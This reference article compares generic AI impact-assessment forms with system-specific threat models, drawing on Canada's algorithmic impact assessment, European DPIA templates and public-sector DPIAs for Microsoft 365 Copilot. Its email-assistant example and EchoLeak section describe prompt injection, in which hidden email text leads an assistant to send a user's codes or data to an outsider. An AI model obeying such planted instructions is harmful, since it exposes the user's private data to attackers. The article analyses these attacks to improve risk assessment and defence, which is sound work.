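# Generic assessment templates and system-specific threat modeling for AI

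## Assessment forms, threat models and the ways they miss a failure

Organisations that build or use AI systems usually try to identify a system's dangers before putting it into use. Some use a template, a standard form with the same questions for every system. Others build a threat model, an analysis of who or what could cause harm through one particular system, how, and what would stop it. Templates came to AI largely from privacy law and public administration, and threat models came largely from software security.

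Choosing between generic templates and system-specific threat modeling is hardest for an organisation with many systems and few experts, such as the US federal government. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a think-tank study of the agencies' own inventories, counts more than 3,600 uses of AI across 41 agencies in 2025, five times the figure for 2023. Agencies marked 445 of them as high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is the main basis for some outcome. Since the start of 2025 the government has advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise. Job listings are a crude measure, because agencies already employed some experts and contractors build many of the systems, but this workforce seems too small to analyse 3,600 systems one by one. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation also lack some of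 the risk information that the White House budget office requires.

Assessment forms are quick to complete. An older version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* had around 80 questions and an estimated completion time of at least 35 minutes. Officials with no security training can fill in most of such a form, and a head office can compare the results. Threat modeling takes a lot of manual work and expert knowledge, according to *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). The practical plan is therefore to complete a form for every system and a threat model for only a few. What an organisation misses under that plan depends on which failures each method finds, and there is little evidence on this. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100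 experts, describes the evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice as limited and gives the lack of incident reporting as one reason.

The difference is easier to see with an example, such as an AI assistant that reads a worker's incoming email, sorts and summarises it, and drafts replies. Such tools are already ordinary office software. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists one that prioritises and categorises incoming mail.

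The Government of Canada's current form, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, covers whether a system uses personal information. For the email assistant, the correct answer is yes, which is useful because the department then knows to bring in its privacy office. But the answer is also yes for a payroll system, so it doesn't distinguish between the two.

Someone building a threat model would instead trace the path of an attack. An outsider sends the worker a message containing a line of white text on a white background, which tells the assistant to find the latest password-reset email and put the code into a web link. When the worker asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the hidden line and follows it because, as Microsoft explains in its security guidance, AI systems take in content and instructions as a single stream. The summary includes the link, the worker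 clicks it, and the code goes to the outsider's server. This attack is called prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads. The last step is to look for ways to stop the attack. Software could mark outside text as untrusted, block links to unknown addresses, or require the worker to approve anything sent outside the organization.

### Six kinds of assessment

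An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured account, usually a questionnaire, of how an automated system may affect people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes the senior official in charge of a programme responsible for completing and publishing one before the system goes into production. The form has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. Departments fill it in at the start of design and again before production, to check that the answers match the system they built. After that, they repeat it on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. The answers add up to an impact level from I to IV, which determines the safeguards the department must adopt.

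In November 2026 the European Commission also announced a draft questionnaire, in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. From 2 December 2027, certain organisations using high-risk AI will have to complete the questionnaire before deployment. Companies and researchers have written many of their own, and *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes an "abundance" of them, including Microsoft's.

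A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is the privacy version, which European and UK law requires when handling personal data is likely to put people at high risk. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data (the "controller") writes it before processing starts. For the email assistant, that would normally be the employer. *DPIA* (Rijo, 2026) lists the four parts that the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, requires: a description of the processing, a judgment on whether it is necessary and proportionate, an assessment of the risks to people, and the safeguards. If the risk remaining after the planned safeguards (the "residual risk") is still high, the controller must consult the regulator before going ahead. The law prescribes no format, but in spring 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, put out an optional template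 for comment. According to the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), national regulators will then adopt it either as their only form or as the pattern for their own.

A model card is a short standard document that describes a model's uses, test results and limits. The developer writes it, usually for the model's release. An employer that buys an email assistant may be able to read a card for the language model inside it, but the card's writers have never seen the employer's mailboxes and do not know which ones contain secrets.

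A safety case is a more ambitious form of assessment, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The company that builds or operates the system normally writes it after adding safeguards but before relying on them, and reviewers can then challenge each step of the argument. For the email assistant, the main claim might be that no outsider can extract confidential mail by writing to an employee, and the company would have to give reviewers evidence for that claim.

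In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. The testers may work for the developer or come from outside. They need a working system to attack, and they record the attacks that succeed. Bengio and colleagues see an advantage over benchmarks in that a red team can adapt its attacks to each system, while a benchmark sets every model the same fixed tasks. They also warn that finding no failures does not show that the risk is low, because testers often miss bugs, particularly when they have little access or few resources.

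A threat model can come earlier, while the system is still being designed. According to Microsoft, engineers, product managers and designers share the work and should return to it often. They commonly begin with a data flow diagram, which shows the system's processes, data stores, outside parties and the data that moves between them. They may then apply a method such as STRIDE, which checks each part of the diagram against six kinds of threat. The result is a list of threats, each with a path, a priority and a planned response. AI developers also use the term more loosely. Bengio and colleagues report that Meta uses threat modelling to anticipate misuse of its models. That work examines a model that thousands of organisations may install, rather than any single installation.

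### Where the line between generic and specific blurs

These assessments range roughly from generic to system-specific. The impact questionnaire is at the generic end. Model cards also have standard headings, though each describes one model, and a DPIA has four compulsory parts applied to one particular use of data. Red-team tests, safety cases and threat models are towards the specific end.

Assessments fall on a line between generic templates and system-specific threat models, depending on where their questions come from. Template writers choose their questions before seeing the system, while threat modelers draw theirs from its design. For example, if a design diagram shows that outside email reaches the model and that the model can write links, threat modelers ask what happens when an email contains instructions for the model.

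In practice, assessment forms and threat models overlap. The EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) is a form, but it includes a threat table with a column headed "How can it be materialised?" and a note recommending data-flow diagrams. A careful employer filling in that column for the email assistant could well write down the white-text attack, and the form would then contain a small threat model.

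A threat model can also end up as generic as a template. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) analyses a healthcare assistant and takes many of its threats from two general catalogs: MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI, and the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of the main risks in software built on language models. It then assigns the threats to eight security boundaries in the actual system, which makes the result specific. A team in a hurry could skip that step, paste in the ten OWASP entries, and call the result a threat model. There is pressure to work this way. When Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues asked developers at a small company what would get them to adopt threat modeling, the developers wanted templates and checklists.

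*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) treats the results of risk modeling as evidence for a safety case, and red-team results can also be used as evidence. A safety case may therefore miss the same failures as the assessments it relies on.

A rough way to check whether a finished document is generic is to replace the system's name with that of a different system. If the document still reads as true, it is generic, whatever its title.

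### Five kinds of miss

An assessment can miss a failure in five ways. Its questions, answers, ratings or follow-up can be flawed, or the system can change after everyone has signed the assessment. These categories were created for this reference, and real failures often fit more than one.

An assessment form can miss a failure that none of its questions cover. The form for the email assistant has questions on personal data, storage and staff access, but none on what happens when a stranger writes to the mailbox, so the white-text attack appears nowhere even though every answer is correct. Threat models that rely on a catalog have the same weakness. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried three published methods on a business tool that reads customer email, and none identified a threat from the AI having too much power to act.

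A form can include the right question and still miss a failure if someone answers it without checking. For example, an employer might tick yes to "Does the assistant keep outside text apart from its instructions?" because the vendor's brochure says so. In the EDPB's template, the writer marks each safeguard as planned, partially implemented or implemented, and a separate field is for discussing whether the measure works, but the writer can fill in both from the brochure.

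An assessment can miss a failure when the team sees the danger but rates it too low. Many organisations multiply likelihood by severity, and Microsoft argues that this breaks down for systems with huge numbers of users. A behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day worldwide, yet its low likelihood keeps the score low. A rating can also be too low because the team lacks information. Under the instructions for Canada's form, officials who do not know an answer should choose the lowest-scoring option, so an unknown risk is scored as a low one. Rijo cites FC Barcelona as a real case of doubtful ratings. The club rated 14 of 17 risks as low and was still fined under the GDPR's article on data protection impact assessments, though the fine concerns the assessment and does not prove that any of the 14 risks came about.

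A team can identify a threat and still fail to act on it. Someone might write the white-text attack into the threat model, rate it high and propose that workers approve every outgoing link, but nobody owns the task and the assistant goes live without the approval step. Microsoft requires an explicit response plan for every threat a team identifies. The developers in the small-company study wanted the method to feed their ticketing system, with clear ownership.

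A failure can also be introduced after the assessment. In March the assistant can only draft replies, and the assessment is sound. In June the vendor ships an update that lets it send them. Canada's directive requires a review when a system's function or scope changes, and the GDPR requires one when the risk changes. Both rules depend on someone at the organisation noticing the update and recognising that it matters.

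The main advantage of a threat model over a form is better questions, which help most directly with the first kind of failure. They may also help with the second and third, because a team that has mapped the path to a failure knows what to verify and how bad the outcome would be. They do little when a task has no owner. So a threat model would not necessarily have caught the problem in every case where a form failed.

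### How anyone can know that an assessment missed something

To show that an assessment missed a failure, one needs the assessment as it stood at the time and separate evidence of the failure. The assessment is often harder to get. Canada publishes its completed questionnaires, but many organisations keep theirs private, and the EDPB's template only has a yes-or-no box for publication.

The clearest evidence that an assessment missed a failure is a later incident, which can expose problems that no test of the model would have found. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children and found that harm occurred most often alongside misuse, poor governance and the setting of use, rather than defects in the model. But the record covers only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, and *Open Problems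 in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes gaps between the ways institutions define, monitor and report them. Assessments that prevented harm also leave no incidents to count, so known misses cannot give a failure rate for forms or threat models.

Incidents are also hard to explain after the fact. When two members of Jiao's team independently coded the kind of failure behind a sample of 150 incidents, their agreement was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Firm conclusions usually require at least 0.80. Sorting misses into the five kinds takes the same sort of judgment and deserves the same caution, especially between "answered on trust" and "rated too low", where the difference may depend on what one employee knew at the time.

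An outside auditor, researcher or rival red team can test the same system before any harm occurs and report something the assessment lacks. If the vendor changed the email assistant between the assessment and the test, the finding may not reflect the quality of the original work. Researchers can avoid that problem by using a system whose weaknesses they already know, as in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026). This gives a clear score, but the test application may not closely resemble any software used in an office.

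The remaining method is to compare the assessment with an independent list of failures, such as an expert's own threat model of the same system or a general catalog like the OWASP Top 10. This is quick and works before anything has gone wrong, but it requires a list that the assessors did not use. The healthcare team built its threats partly from the OWASP list, so checking its work against that list would prove very little. A matching heading is also weak evidence that the assessors found the failure. An assessment of the email assistant could contain the words "prompt injection" and count as a match even if no one had noticed that the assistant can write links.

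## Impact assessment questionnaires in government, a classroom and a streaming company

Canada's federal government publishes its assessment questionnaire and departments' completed copies, so outsiders can see how the answers led to a risk level. The completed forms don't show how officials arrived at their answers or which dangers nobody thought of. Two studies of people filling in similar forms, one with students and one with product teams at a streaming company, provide some evidence on both points.

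### How Canada's form turns answers into a level

The risk questions in Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment cover six areas, and the answers add points to a "raw impact score". Using personal data, for example, adds points. According to the Government of Canada, a system can receive up to 22 points for the project, 17 for the system itself, 15 for the algorithm, 8 for the type of decision, 52 for its impact and 55 for its data. The score as a percentage of the 169-point maximum determines the impact level. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit research group, the Treasury Board set each question's points by judging its importance relative to the others.

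The safeguard questions are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of these, which takes 62 points, gets a flat 15% reduction in its raw risk score. A department with fewer points gets no reduction.

A system with 88 risk points, or 52%, is in Level III. It stays there with 61 safeguard points, but with 62 its score falls by 15% to 74.8 points, or 44%, which puts it in Level II. A deduction of this size changes the level only for systems near the bottom of a band, which in Level III means scores from 51% to just under 59%.

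These are some of the main duties that come with each level in the 2023 text of the directive from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat:

| Level | Score | Outside expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | System may decide alone | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | System may decide alone | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person must decide | Deputy head of the department |
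| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person must decide | Treasury Board |

The experts can come from government, a university, a non-governmental organisation or a contractor. A department can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. Training requirements also depend on the level. A Level II system needs only documentation, Level III adds training courses, and Level IV requires recurring courses and a way to verify that staff have completed them.

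In the example above, the 62nd safeguard point removes the requirements for a person to make the final decision, for the deputy head's approval and for the training courses. These requirements are safeguards too, and the human decision-maker is probably the most valuable of them, though it makes some sense to ask less of a department whose system is well protected.

Safeguards that departments add after the first assessment can count in the second, pre-production one. Under the government's guidance, carrying out the measures required at a given level doesn't change the level. Only a new assessment can do that, and the second assessment is a new one.

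### What the level can hide

Because the score is a sum, a system can do very badly in one area and still get a middling total. Suppose a system gets the maximum for both impact and type of decision, and zero for everything else. It would score 60 points out of 169, or 36%, and land in Level II, which the government describes as "moderate impact". Few real systems would score this way, since those with grave effects on people usually get points for personal data too. But this system would need at least 27 more points from the other areas to reach Level III. A simple program that uses little data could therefore make a very serious decision about a person and stay at a level that doesn't require human involvement.

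The safeguard score has a similar weakness. Only 10 of its 77 points are for consultation, so a department that earns none of them can still score 67 points, or 87%, and get the full deduction. The people a system affects may know about failures that its builders haven't considered, but the scoring gives departments little reason to consult them.

A measured impact also differs from the harm behind it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a face recognition model whose accuracy differs by no more than 10% between young Black women and older white men. The developer can meet that target without learning anything about the distress and financial loss the model causes people it repeatedly fails to recognise. A percentage on Canada's form is even less direct, because it combines dozens of such indirect answers. Nobody can tell from "44%" which event would hurt someone, and a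 threat model starts with that event.

Two rules together create a more practical problem. As the previous section explained, officials who don't know an answer choose the lowest-scoring option. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, only projects at Level II or above need peer review. A department that knows little about a vendor's product may therefore score low enough to be exempt from peer review, where an expert might have noticed how little it knew.

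One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning system for managing employment insurance work. The department recorded 30 risk points and 29 safeguard points, which made it a Level I system. Level I systems need no peer review, no notice to clients and no analysis of how they affect people of different genders and backgrounds. The rating may well be correct, since the assessment describes officers who recalculate a client's file if the client makes an inquiry, and a separate branch that reviews contentious issues. But because no outside expert had to review the system, readers have to rely on the department's own answers.

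### Systems that never reach the form

Canada's directive covers systems that make or support an administrative decision, which the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes as any decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The email assistant from the previous section would probably fall outside the directive, because it summarises a worker's mail and drafts replies rather than judging anybody's claim. The department could therefore install it without filling in the form, and the white-text attack would go unexamined even if the form included a question about it.

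Many government systems may fall outside the directive. In November 2025 Canada released its first register of federal AI systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed the full register in *Bureaucratic Silences*. It lists 409 systems from 42 departments and agencies, 86% of them for internal use. An internal tool can still support a decision about a member of the public, so not all of these are outside the directive, but the figure suggests that the mandatory form applies to a minority of the government's AI.

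The register is also a template, with set fields such as a system's purpose, users, developer and data sources. Das and colleagues coded the entries for how they describe the technology, the administrative process around it and the judgment of the staff who use it. They found much about technical capabilities and efficiency, but little about training, staff discretion or how anyone handles uncertain outputs. They conclude that the register makes AI look like "reliable tooling" rather than "contestable decision-making". They studied the entries and not the systems, so a department with a thin entry may still train its staff well. They also expect other countries' registers to have the same gaps, which is plausible, but a study of one register can't establish it. The omission matters because an AI error often does damage only if the person reading the output accepts it, and the register gives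 an analyst little help in tracing how that could happen.

Some departments have also skipped required assessments. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, written while the directive was still new, cites a *Globe and Mail* report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. The newspaper also found that the Department of National Defence had failed to carry out an assessment. More assessments have since been submitted, and the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* now includes one from August 2025 on face recognition in the passport programme. *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, who manage the form, lists peer review, periodic review and the timing of publication among the challenges of the process. The Government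 of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would make officials responsible for approving an assessment as well as completing and publishing it.

ArriveCAN, an app for travellers entering Canada, comes closest to being a Canadian example of a system that went wrong after its assessment was published. In October 2021 the Public Health Agency of Canada published an assessment of the part of the app that recognised proof of vaccination. The Auditor General of Canada's *Report 1—ArriveCAN* (2024) later found deficiencies in the testing of the app, and management practices that were "missing at the most basic levels". The audit covers the whole app and its contracts, while the assessment covers one function. We therefore can't conclude that the assessment missed a particular failure, only that an organisation can publish a questionnaire for part of a project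 whose testing is poor.

### Three forms in one classroom

Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, investigated whether the questions in an impact assessment change people's thinking, which a completed form doesn't show. They studied 38 students on a university AI ethics course. In a single 80-minute online class, they randomly assigned the students to teams of three or four. Each student played a machine-learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of the product's users.

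Every team worked for an imaginary company with a lifelike video chatbot. Half of the students had a general-purpose version, in which the user could choose the chatbot's characteristics, and the other half had a version that would conduct first interviews with job applicants. Each team then completed one of three forms:

- Canada's form, which consists mostly of closed questions and calculates a score as the team answers.
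- A voluntary form from the US government's Chief Information Officers Council, which was still at the "alpha" stage.
- Microsoft's form, a PDF with mostly open questions and tables to fill in.

The students answered nearly the same questionnaire individually before and after the exercise. Half of them changed their minds about which of seven values, such as fairness, safety or privacy, was most urgent for their product. Average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, and excitement fell slightly. It's hard to know how much the forms caused these changes, because no group discussed the product without one. An hour of conversation with teammates might have had a similar effect.

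The differences between the forms are better evidence, because in two cases students' new concerns matched something specific in the form they had used. Five students who had used Microsoft's form listed stereotyping among their top three issues afterwards, and nobody who had used another form did. Several users of the US form became worried about children, and it was the only form with a question about people under 18.

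Since Johnson and Heidari assigned the teams at random, the wording of the forms is the most likely explanation. But only 14 students, or about four teams, used Microsoft's form, and some of the five may have picked up the idea from each other. The researchers ran no significance tests and call their figures suggestive.

If the effect is real, template writers have a lot of influence over what assessors worry about. This can be useful. After filling in the forms, students raised subjects that none of them had listed before, such as job losses, and more of them proposed concrete remedies. But the questionnaire only had room for three issues, so a new concern could displace an old one, even a good one. Before seeing any form, students with the interview chatbot had worried that applicants would game it by reciting the right keywords, and students with the general-purpose chatbot had worried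 about identity theft through deepfakes. They had identified these dangers in about five minutes from a one-paragraph description of the product, which is a very crude form of threat modeling.

The students' complaints point to other ways a form can go wrong. One user of Canada's form noticed that many of the safeguard questions asked whether a procedure existed but set no standard for what it should contain. A department could therefore collect points towards its 15% deduction for a procedure that doesn't work. In the terms of the previous section, this failure goes undetected because someone answered on trust. Other students couldn't understand how their answers produced the score. One wanted to review a finished draft to see which choices would have lowered the score. This would help assessors understand the form, but it would also help dishonest assessors manipulate the result.

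Teams with the general-purpose chatbot had the most trouble, because much of Canada's form assumes that the system has one known use. Whichever product they had, teams also had to guess basic facts about its design. The exercise itself caused some of these problems, but Johnson and Heidari argue that real teams know just as little early in design. If teams wait until the product is finished, they will know more, but the product will be harder to change. Practitioners who took part in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) wanted to use their template to guide design as well as for compliance before launch. Canada's rule that departments complete the form twice is a sensible compromise, provided that they take the second round seriously.

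The classroom study examined where people direct their attention. It could not measure how many failures the forms missed, because the products were imaginary and never failed. The students also had no experience of hiring and no real employer to please.

It also reports that one student complained that Canada's form had no question about accessibility. The government has since added some. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)* describes an early version with around 57 questions. A later version had 85, and the current one has 106. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the team in charge calls the assessment a work in progress.

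Once the government adds a question to the form, every department that fills it in has to answer that question. This is an advantage over threat modeling, where what one team discovers may never reach other teams. But someone must first notice that the question is missing, and adding it makes the form longer for every department, including those whose systems it doesn't apply to.

### 107 assessments at a streaming company

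Product teams know their systems far better than students know an imaginary chatbot. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024) carried out 107 assessments with teams that built recommendation, personalisation and subscription systems at a large audio-streaming company, and interviewed eight employees about the process. The form had more than two dozen questions, many of them open, including one about "realistic worst case scenarios". Each team had a representative with training in the subject, who helped answer the questions, reviewed the answers and turned the problems into a work plan.

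With this help, the teams named harms that would not apply to most other products. One model compiled an artist's work only if the artist had a minimum number of tracks, so artists with small catalogues got no compilations. Systems that favour popular artists could deprive newcomers of listeners and income. Errors in the subscription systems could close genuine customers' accounts. Recommendations might be less relevant in countries where the company had just launched and had little data, and searches might work less well for niche genres or in languages other than English.

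Almost none of this would be true of a payroll system. So generic questions can produce specific answers when they are open-ended and the people answering know the system. Among the cases so far, this is the best evidence for templates, although it supports a template used with a trained colleague. A company that copied the form but left out the representatives might get much weaker answers.

The company had trained its staff on researcher Kate Crawford's distinction between harms of allocation, where a system distributes opportunities or resources unfairly, and harms of representation, where it stereotypes or demeans a group. The teams' concerns didn't fit neatly into these or any other published categories. The closest matches were Crawford's categories and a longer list by Renee Shelby and colleagues, which adds poor quality of service, damage to relationships and harm to society. Even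 after training, product teams often found the academic terms too vague to act on.

The poor fit also makes assessments hard to check against an independent list. The company treated quality of service as a resource, so it could file poor recommendations in a new market under allocation. Shelby's list has a separate heading for them. Someone who compared only the headings might think the teams had missed a problem they had described.

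A more tailored list of harms might help. Ashar and colleagues point to existing lists for language models, public services and AI privacy risks, and suggest that future lists offer more for particular fields. A list for audio streaming could include small catalogues and niche genres, so a new team would be less likely to overlook them. But the company learned about these harms by asking open questions, so a tailored list works best as a supplement to such questions. The classroom study suggests that people may otherwise concentrate on what is listed.

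The teams had more difficulty with harms that arise between systems. Suppose one team's model labels songs by genre and another team's model uses the labels to build playlists. If the first team doesn't know what a wrong label does to a playlist, and the second doesn't know that the labels are less accurate for some languages, both could fill in their forms correctly without mentioning the problem. Teams at the company reported this sort of gap. They didn't always fully understand how their systems combined to produce what a listener saw, and some had inherited old systems after reorganisations and had little working knowledge of them.

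The company's form covered the systems on either side of each model and possible downstream effects, so the questions were not to blame for the missing knowledge. A threat model might have done better, since a data flow diagram of the whole service would show the connection between the labels and the playlists. But if the labelling team drew the diagram alone, it would probably have the same gap as the team's form. Bringing the two teams together matters more here than the choice of method, and teams can easily skip that step when each completes a form separately.

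The assessments did lead to changes. Ashar and colleagues credit them with:

- formal projects that improved search and recommendations
- better data for tracking the platform's effects
- less use of data that the products didn't need
- extra safety mechanisms against unintended amplification of content
- support for work on dangerous and deceptive content.

They give no figures for any of these, and they were evaluating a process they had helped carry out. They also didn't compare the harms that teams named with later complaints or incidents, so the study doesn't show how many failures the 107 assessments missed. The assessments relied on what employees knew, and the researchers acknowledge that they still need a way to involve people who have experienced harm. For example, an artist whose songs never appeared in a compilation might have pointed out harms that employees missed.

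Many teams found problems but couldn't get them fixed. They lacked the time and engineers to run the tests that the central guidance called for, and fixes had to compete with product commitments. When the cause lay in another team's system, they often had little influence over that team's priorities. Interviewees said that vague guidance made people less invested in the work, and that being told it was the right thing to do did not always motivate them. They wanted detailed playbooks, thresholds that would trigger an alert, and clarity about who makes decisions. The developers in Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' study wanted similar things from threat modeling, which suggests that switching methods would not have solved this problem, since the same engineers would still have had to find time for the fixes.

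## Microsoft 365 Copilot and its data protection assessments

Canada's published questionnaires each cover a different system, so when one shows little risk, it is hard to tell whether the assessment is weak or the system is safe. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, allows a better comparison because public bodies in Britain, the Netherlands and Denmark have all written data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) for it. Microsoft also offers a fill-in form to customers who need a DPIA. Readers can check these documents against two failures. In 2025 researchers showed that a single incoming email could make Copilot leak a user's data, and in early 2026 Copilot reportedly summarised emails labelled confidential.

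### What Copilot reads

When a worker asks Copilot for the latest news on a project, Copilot searches the worker's emails, chats, calendar, meetings and documents through a service called Microsoft Graph. It adds the relevant passages to the request, and a language model writes an answer from both. According to Microsoft, Copilot shows people only material they already have permission to view.

Copilot gives users no new permissions, but this protects less than it seems to, because staff often have permission to view things they shouldn't. Norway's data protection authority calls Copilot a "clone" of the user, in a passage reproduced in Økonomistyrelsen's *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), a DPIA from the Danish agency responsible for state purchasing. Copilot quickly finds files that the user didn't know were there, and the Norwegian authority adds that organisations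 very often store personal data where the wrong people can open it. IBD (2025), which advises Dutch municipalities on information security, gives the same warning about poorly restricted documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system.

The problem may be larger at NHS England, where many health organisations share one Microsoft environment. Davenport (2025) explains in *Data Protection Impact Assessment* that every user of that environment can open a file set to "public", and that Copilot can include it in an answer.

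Email also exposes Copilot to outside attackers, because anyone can send a message that it may later read. Copilot combined private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, argues that any system with all three has the same security problem.

### EchoLeak

The 2025 flaw is known as EchoLeak, and is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. An outsider could send a worker an email containing hidden instructions for Copilot. If the worker later asked Copilot a routine question and it retrieved the email, Copilot would follow the instructions, and private data would leave the organisation without the worker clicking on anything. In a case study of the flaw, Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe it as a chain of several bypasses. One defeated the filter Microsoft had built to detect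 hidden instructions, and others defeated its controls on links and outside content.

The security company Aim Security discovered the EchoLeak vulnerability, which received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to Advisori's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Sentra, another security company, reports that Microsoft fixed it in May 2025, before its public disclosure in June, and found no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack.

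Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, a security researcher's blog post, had already described an attack that also began with a malicious email and could steal a user's messages. The researcher reported the full attack to Microsoft in February 2024 and published it later that year.

A customer could hardly have discovered the exact EchoLeak flaw, because it depended on how several of Microsoft's internal defences worked together. Even Microsoft, which could see all of those defences, missed it. But any customer could see that outside email reached Copilot and that Copilot could read confidential files. It is reasonable to expect a customer to treat that path as a risk in its DPIA and to look for evidence that something blocks it.

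### The privacy regulator's own draft

In August 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, drafted a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for a pilot of Microsoft 365 Copilot with about 30 staff. Yacomine, in *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)*, wrote that Microsoft's existing controls offered protections such as "preventing prompt injections", and supported this with a page of Microsoft's own documentation, attached as an appendix. The form also records that the cyber security team had not completed a security assessment.

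The draft addressed prompt injection, but it used the vendor's description of a safeguard in place of evidence that the safeguard worked. The word "preventing" was also too strong. Microsoft (2025) later described its defences as a mixture of deterministic measures, which always block a known method of attack, and probabilistic ones, which only make an attack less likely to succeed.

The ICO's internal reviewers noticed much of this. They called the draft "just a general DPIA" and told the project team to explain what the ICO itself would use Copilot for. They also described a security assessment as "vital". The team agreed, shared the DPIA with an information security consultant, and put the assessment on a list of tasks to finish before processing began. The reviewers also objected that the draft largely assumed the data was accurate, and that this wasn't enough to justify the team's medium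 score for the risk.

The team accepted the criticism about uses but argued that no list of them would stay current, because Microsoft keeps changing what Copilot does. Any system-specific assessment of a product that the vendor updates remotely faces this problem. But these changes are also a reason to revise the list regularly, since a new function may create a new path for an attack.

The risk table is blacked out in the public copy, so outsiders can't tell whether it included prompt injection or how the ICO scored that risk. The scoring instructions are still readable, and they have two weaknesses. Writers must score a risk's probability as if all the safeguards were already in place, so an untested safeguard can get full credit. The lowest probability band, 0–5%, also includes the example of a risk that has not occurred before, which describes any new kind of attack. However, the instructions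 tell writers to consider attackers' motivation and capability, so a careful writer could still give a new attack a higher score.

### Five risks at NHS England

NHS England issued version 2.0 of its DPIA on 28 July 2025, the month after the EchoLeak disclosure, as it prepared to offer Copilot across its shared environment. Davenport lists five risks:

| Risk | Rating before safeguards | Residual risk |
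|---|---|---|
| Weak permissions let users see information they shouldn't | Medium | Low |
| Unauthorised access leads to a data breach | Medium | Low |
| Users misuse data after a breach | Low | Low |
| Staff keep old permissions after they move or leave | Medium | Low |
| Web searches send data outside the UK and EU | Medium | To be confirmed |

None of these is prompt injection, which appears only in a list of protections that Microsoft switches on automatically. Although an EchoLeak attack would cause a data breach, the safeguards for the data breach entry are an acceptable use policy and local privacy monitoring. A policy can require staff to report files they shouldn't be able to see, but it can't stop a stranger from emailing an attack. The entry was probably written with careless or curious employees in mind.

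The DPIA also has rules against data loss, most of which apply when someone shares sensitive content with other people. In an attack like EchoLeak, no employee shares anything, so these rules might never take effect.

NHS England came close to the right analysis, because its DPIA includes a data flow diagram, the usual starting point for a threat model. In the accompanying description, the flow begins when a user types a prompt. Copilot then collects the user's content and passes it to the language model. If the team had also traced who wrote that content, they would have found that some of it comes from outsiders who email the user.

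The omission of prompt injection also looks like an answer given on trust, though NHS England may have examined that risk in a separate security assessment. The July update was a good opportunity to reconsider it. But the approvals for the safeguards against the first three risks are dated October 2024, when the pilot version was written. This suggests that nobody reopened them after EchoLeak.

The web search entry concerns Copilot's ability to turn a user's prompt into a query for Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The query may contain personal data, and NHS England can't control where Bing processes it. Davenport rated this risk "more likely than not", the highest likelihood on the form. The proposed safeguard was to reconsider whether to leave web search on, and a comment beside it reads "Pending decision". The information asset owner approved the document in July with that decision still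 open.

### The form that Microsoft wrote

Microsoft published its fill-in DPIA for public bodies in June 2025, the same month as the EchoLeak disclosure. heise's *Microsoft releases privacy aids for M365 and Copilot* lists four such forms, with a company version and a public-sector version each for Copilot and Office 365. The Copilot form for public bodies broadly follows a sample from Ireland's privacy regulator. It contains sample answers that customers can adapt, and explanations.

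The risk chapter has seven suggested areas:

- notification of data breaches
- outside attackers who get past access controls
- employees who see data they shouldn't
- business continuity
- audit and monitoring
- cloud policies
- data governance.

The area on outside attackers covers phishing, password guessing and badly configured accounts, but not instructions hidden in an email. Only the area on employees describes a source of risk specific to Copilot, which is unexpected answers that reveal personal data. The sources of risk in the other six areas would apply equally to Word and Outlook without any AI, so they are generic by the name-swapping check from the first section.

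The form also makes it easy to reach a reassuring conclusion. In five of the seven areas, the sample answer describes the customer as "confident" in some protection, usually one that Microsoft provides. The boxes for likelihood and severity are blank. An official in a hurry could therefore accept a ready-made explanation of why a risk is under control before estimating how large it is.

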